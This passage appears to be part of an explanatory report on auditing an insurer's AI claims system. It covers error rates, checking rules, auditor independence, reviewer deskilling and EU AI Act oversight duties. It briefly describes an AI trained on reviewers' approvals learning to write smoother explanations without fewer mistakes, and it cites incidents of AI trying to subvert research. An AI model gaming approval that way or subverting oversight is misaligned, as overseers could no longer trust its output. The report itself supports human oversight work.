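Separate rates matter because the overall figure is accurate but leads to the wrong policy, and because people tend to carry an impression from one kind of work to another. Adding up both columns gives 75 errors in 1,800 claims, or 4.2%, which is about twice the true rate because the auditor oversampled injury claims. Weighting each rate by its share of the work gives 80% × 0.4% + 20% × 7.9%, or about 1.9%. The report should print this figure so that readers who want a single number don't have to calculate it. Equal samples suit this insurer because Neyman allocation would give the two types almost the same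 number of checks.

Counts let the supervisor see how much evidence there is. One windscreen error in 150 claims is an error rate of 0.7%, but a second error would have raised it to 1.3%, which is above break-even. A supervisor who saw only percentages might change the policy every month. The interval, calculated from all six audits, shows the range of error rates consistent with the evidence.

Supervisors can use the row of monthly counts to check whether the error rate is changing, which people in the face-detection and textbook experiments judged badly. Injury errors ranged from 10 to 14 a month, a narrower range than chance alone would often produce at a steady 8% error rate, so there is no sign of a trend. The row begins at the last update because earlier audits measured a different version of the AI.

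The page should also show a few real errors in full, with the file, the AI's decision and the auditor's reasons. These give the supervisor the kind of lesson that helped Stone and Opel's students tell easy cases from hard ones. They also let the supervisor challenge the auditor, which matters because someone who doesn't accept that the errors are errors is unlikely to accept the rate. The insurer might show the one windscreen error and three of the 13 injury errors, picked at random. If it picked the most shocking ones, or showed them without the counts, the supervisor could easily conclude that the AI was much worse than it is.

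No experiment has tested this report as a whole on people who supervise an AI for months. Evidence supports some of its parts, and the reasons for the others come from the arithmetic of audits.

### Writing the new checking rule

At the measured error rates, leaving a claim unchecked costs an average of $79 for injuries and $4.40 for windscreens. A check costs $10, so the insurer should check injury claims and accept the errors in windscreen claims.

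The interval for windscreen claims extends just past break-even, to 1.14%. If the true rate is that high, stopping the checks would cost the insurer about $11,000 a month, but if the measured rate is right, stopping would save about $44,000 a month. A cautious supervisor might want to wait for more audits, though it could easily take another six months for the whole interval to fall below 1%.

Since people don't always act on a figure they accept, the report should end with a rule that the supervisor signs:

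1. Check every injury claim.
2. Check no windscreen claims beyond the monthly audit.
3. If an audit finds three or more errors in 150 windscreen claims, audit another 300 straight away.
4. If the supplier updates the AI, go back to checking everything until a larger audit of the new version is complete.

While the windscreen error rate stays at 0.5%, the third step will trigger a needless extra audit about once every two years. If the rate rises to 2%, it will trigger one in less than two months on average. At the measured rates, the new policy costs about $56,000 a month instead of $100,000, with $20,000 going to checks and $36,000 to windscreen errors.

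A month later, the insurer can check whether and where a report failed. It can ask the supervisor to recall the error rate for injury claims and predict the next audit's result, and it can look up which claims the supervisor sent for checking. A supervisor who remembers 7.9% but again predicts three errors doesn't believe the figure. One who predicts 12 and still sends windscreen claims for checking believes it but hasn't acted on it. More evidence might help the first supervisor. The second may need a manager's permission, or may fear being blamed for an error that a check would have caught.

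### Who should produce the figures

A supervisor has good reason to doubt an error rate from someone who benefits from a low one. The supplier wants to keep the contract, and the reviewer would be counting errors they missed themselves. The supervisor may also benefit, if they recommended the AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes "role separation", under which nobody who gains from having an AI's output approved oversees that AI. The same principle applies to auditors. At the insurer, the senior adjuster who reworks the claims could report to the compliance department instead of the claims manager, and should earn the same whatever the audit finds.

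Targets can undermine an independent auditor too. Someone who has to finish 20 files a day can save time by marking the AI's work correct when unsure. Mitchell and colleagues advise employers to remove targets that discourage careful scrutiny, such as those that reward volume.

Their larger argument is that people who mostly approve an AI's work get less practice at doing the work themselves, and so become worse at spotting its mistakes. Their recommended remedies include regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and planted errors. Their position paper draws on earlier research, some of it preliminary, and they haven't tested the remedies together. Loss of skill could also undermine audits, because if the insurer's adjusters stop deciding claims by hand, in a few years there may be nobody left who can establish ground truth. Blind audits offer some protection,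 because the auditor has to work through each file without the AI's answer. Rotating several adjusters through the auditing job would give more of them this practice.

Some of the same remedies can turn into surveillance if an employer tracks how long reviewers spend on each file, how often they overrule the AI and how many planted errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse these data to judge performance, and that people will learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open over lunch. The insurer can avoid much of this by reporting catch rates for the team, since the supervisor doesn't need individual scores to set the checking rule.

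They also warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, an AI trained on those approvals may produce smoother explanations without making fewer mistakes. An insurer that sends feedback to its supplier should therefore send the audited answers rather than the reviewer's approvals.

Companies that use AI to develop AI face a similar problem, with more at stake. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over this research and how that affects human oversight. The measure closest to the insurer's audit is the share of AI-produced work, such as code or analyses of experiments, that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. The paper suggests looking at this alongside a survey of how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions. A company would have reason for concern if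 both were rising.

Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take companies more effort than any other they recommend for tracking oversight, because somebody has to label each piece of work with the oversight it received. It is also easy to misread. Suppose 3% of the code that people reviewed closely has defects, compared with 1% of the code that nobody reviewed. Close review may still be working well if the company reserves it for the hardest code. To measure the effect of review, the company would have to compare similar pieces of work, ideally by choosing at random which ones to review closely.

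People outside the company might never see the audit results. For confidential reporting to governments, Chan and colleagues consider measures other than defect rates the most promising, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which an AI tried to subvert the research. They suggest that third parties use public sources to estimate what they can, such as the number of researchers a company employs. Nobody could estimate a defect rate this way, so an independent check would require auditors with access to the company's work.

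### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

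The duties fall on organisations rather than on the individual overseer. Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it, state its accuracy in the instructions and monitor its performance in use. Deployers, which use the system in their work, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system runs. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system type, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

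These duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer in the example, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on windscreen and injury claims. Even for a system on the list, the Act doesn't specifically require a deployer to audit random outputs or to find out what its overseers believe the error rate is.
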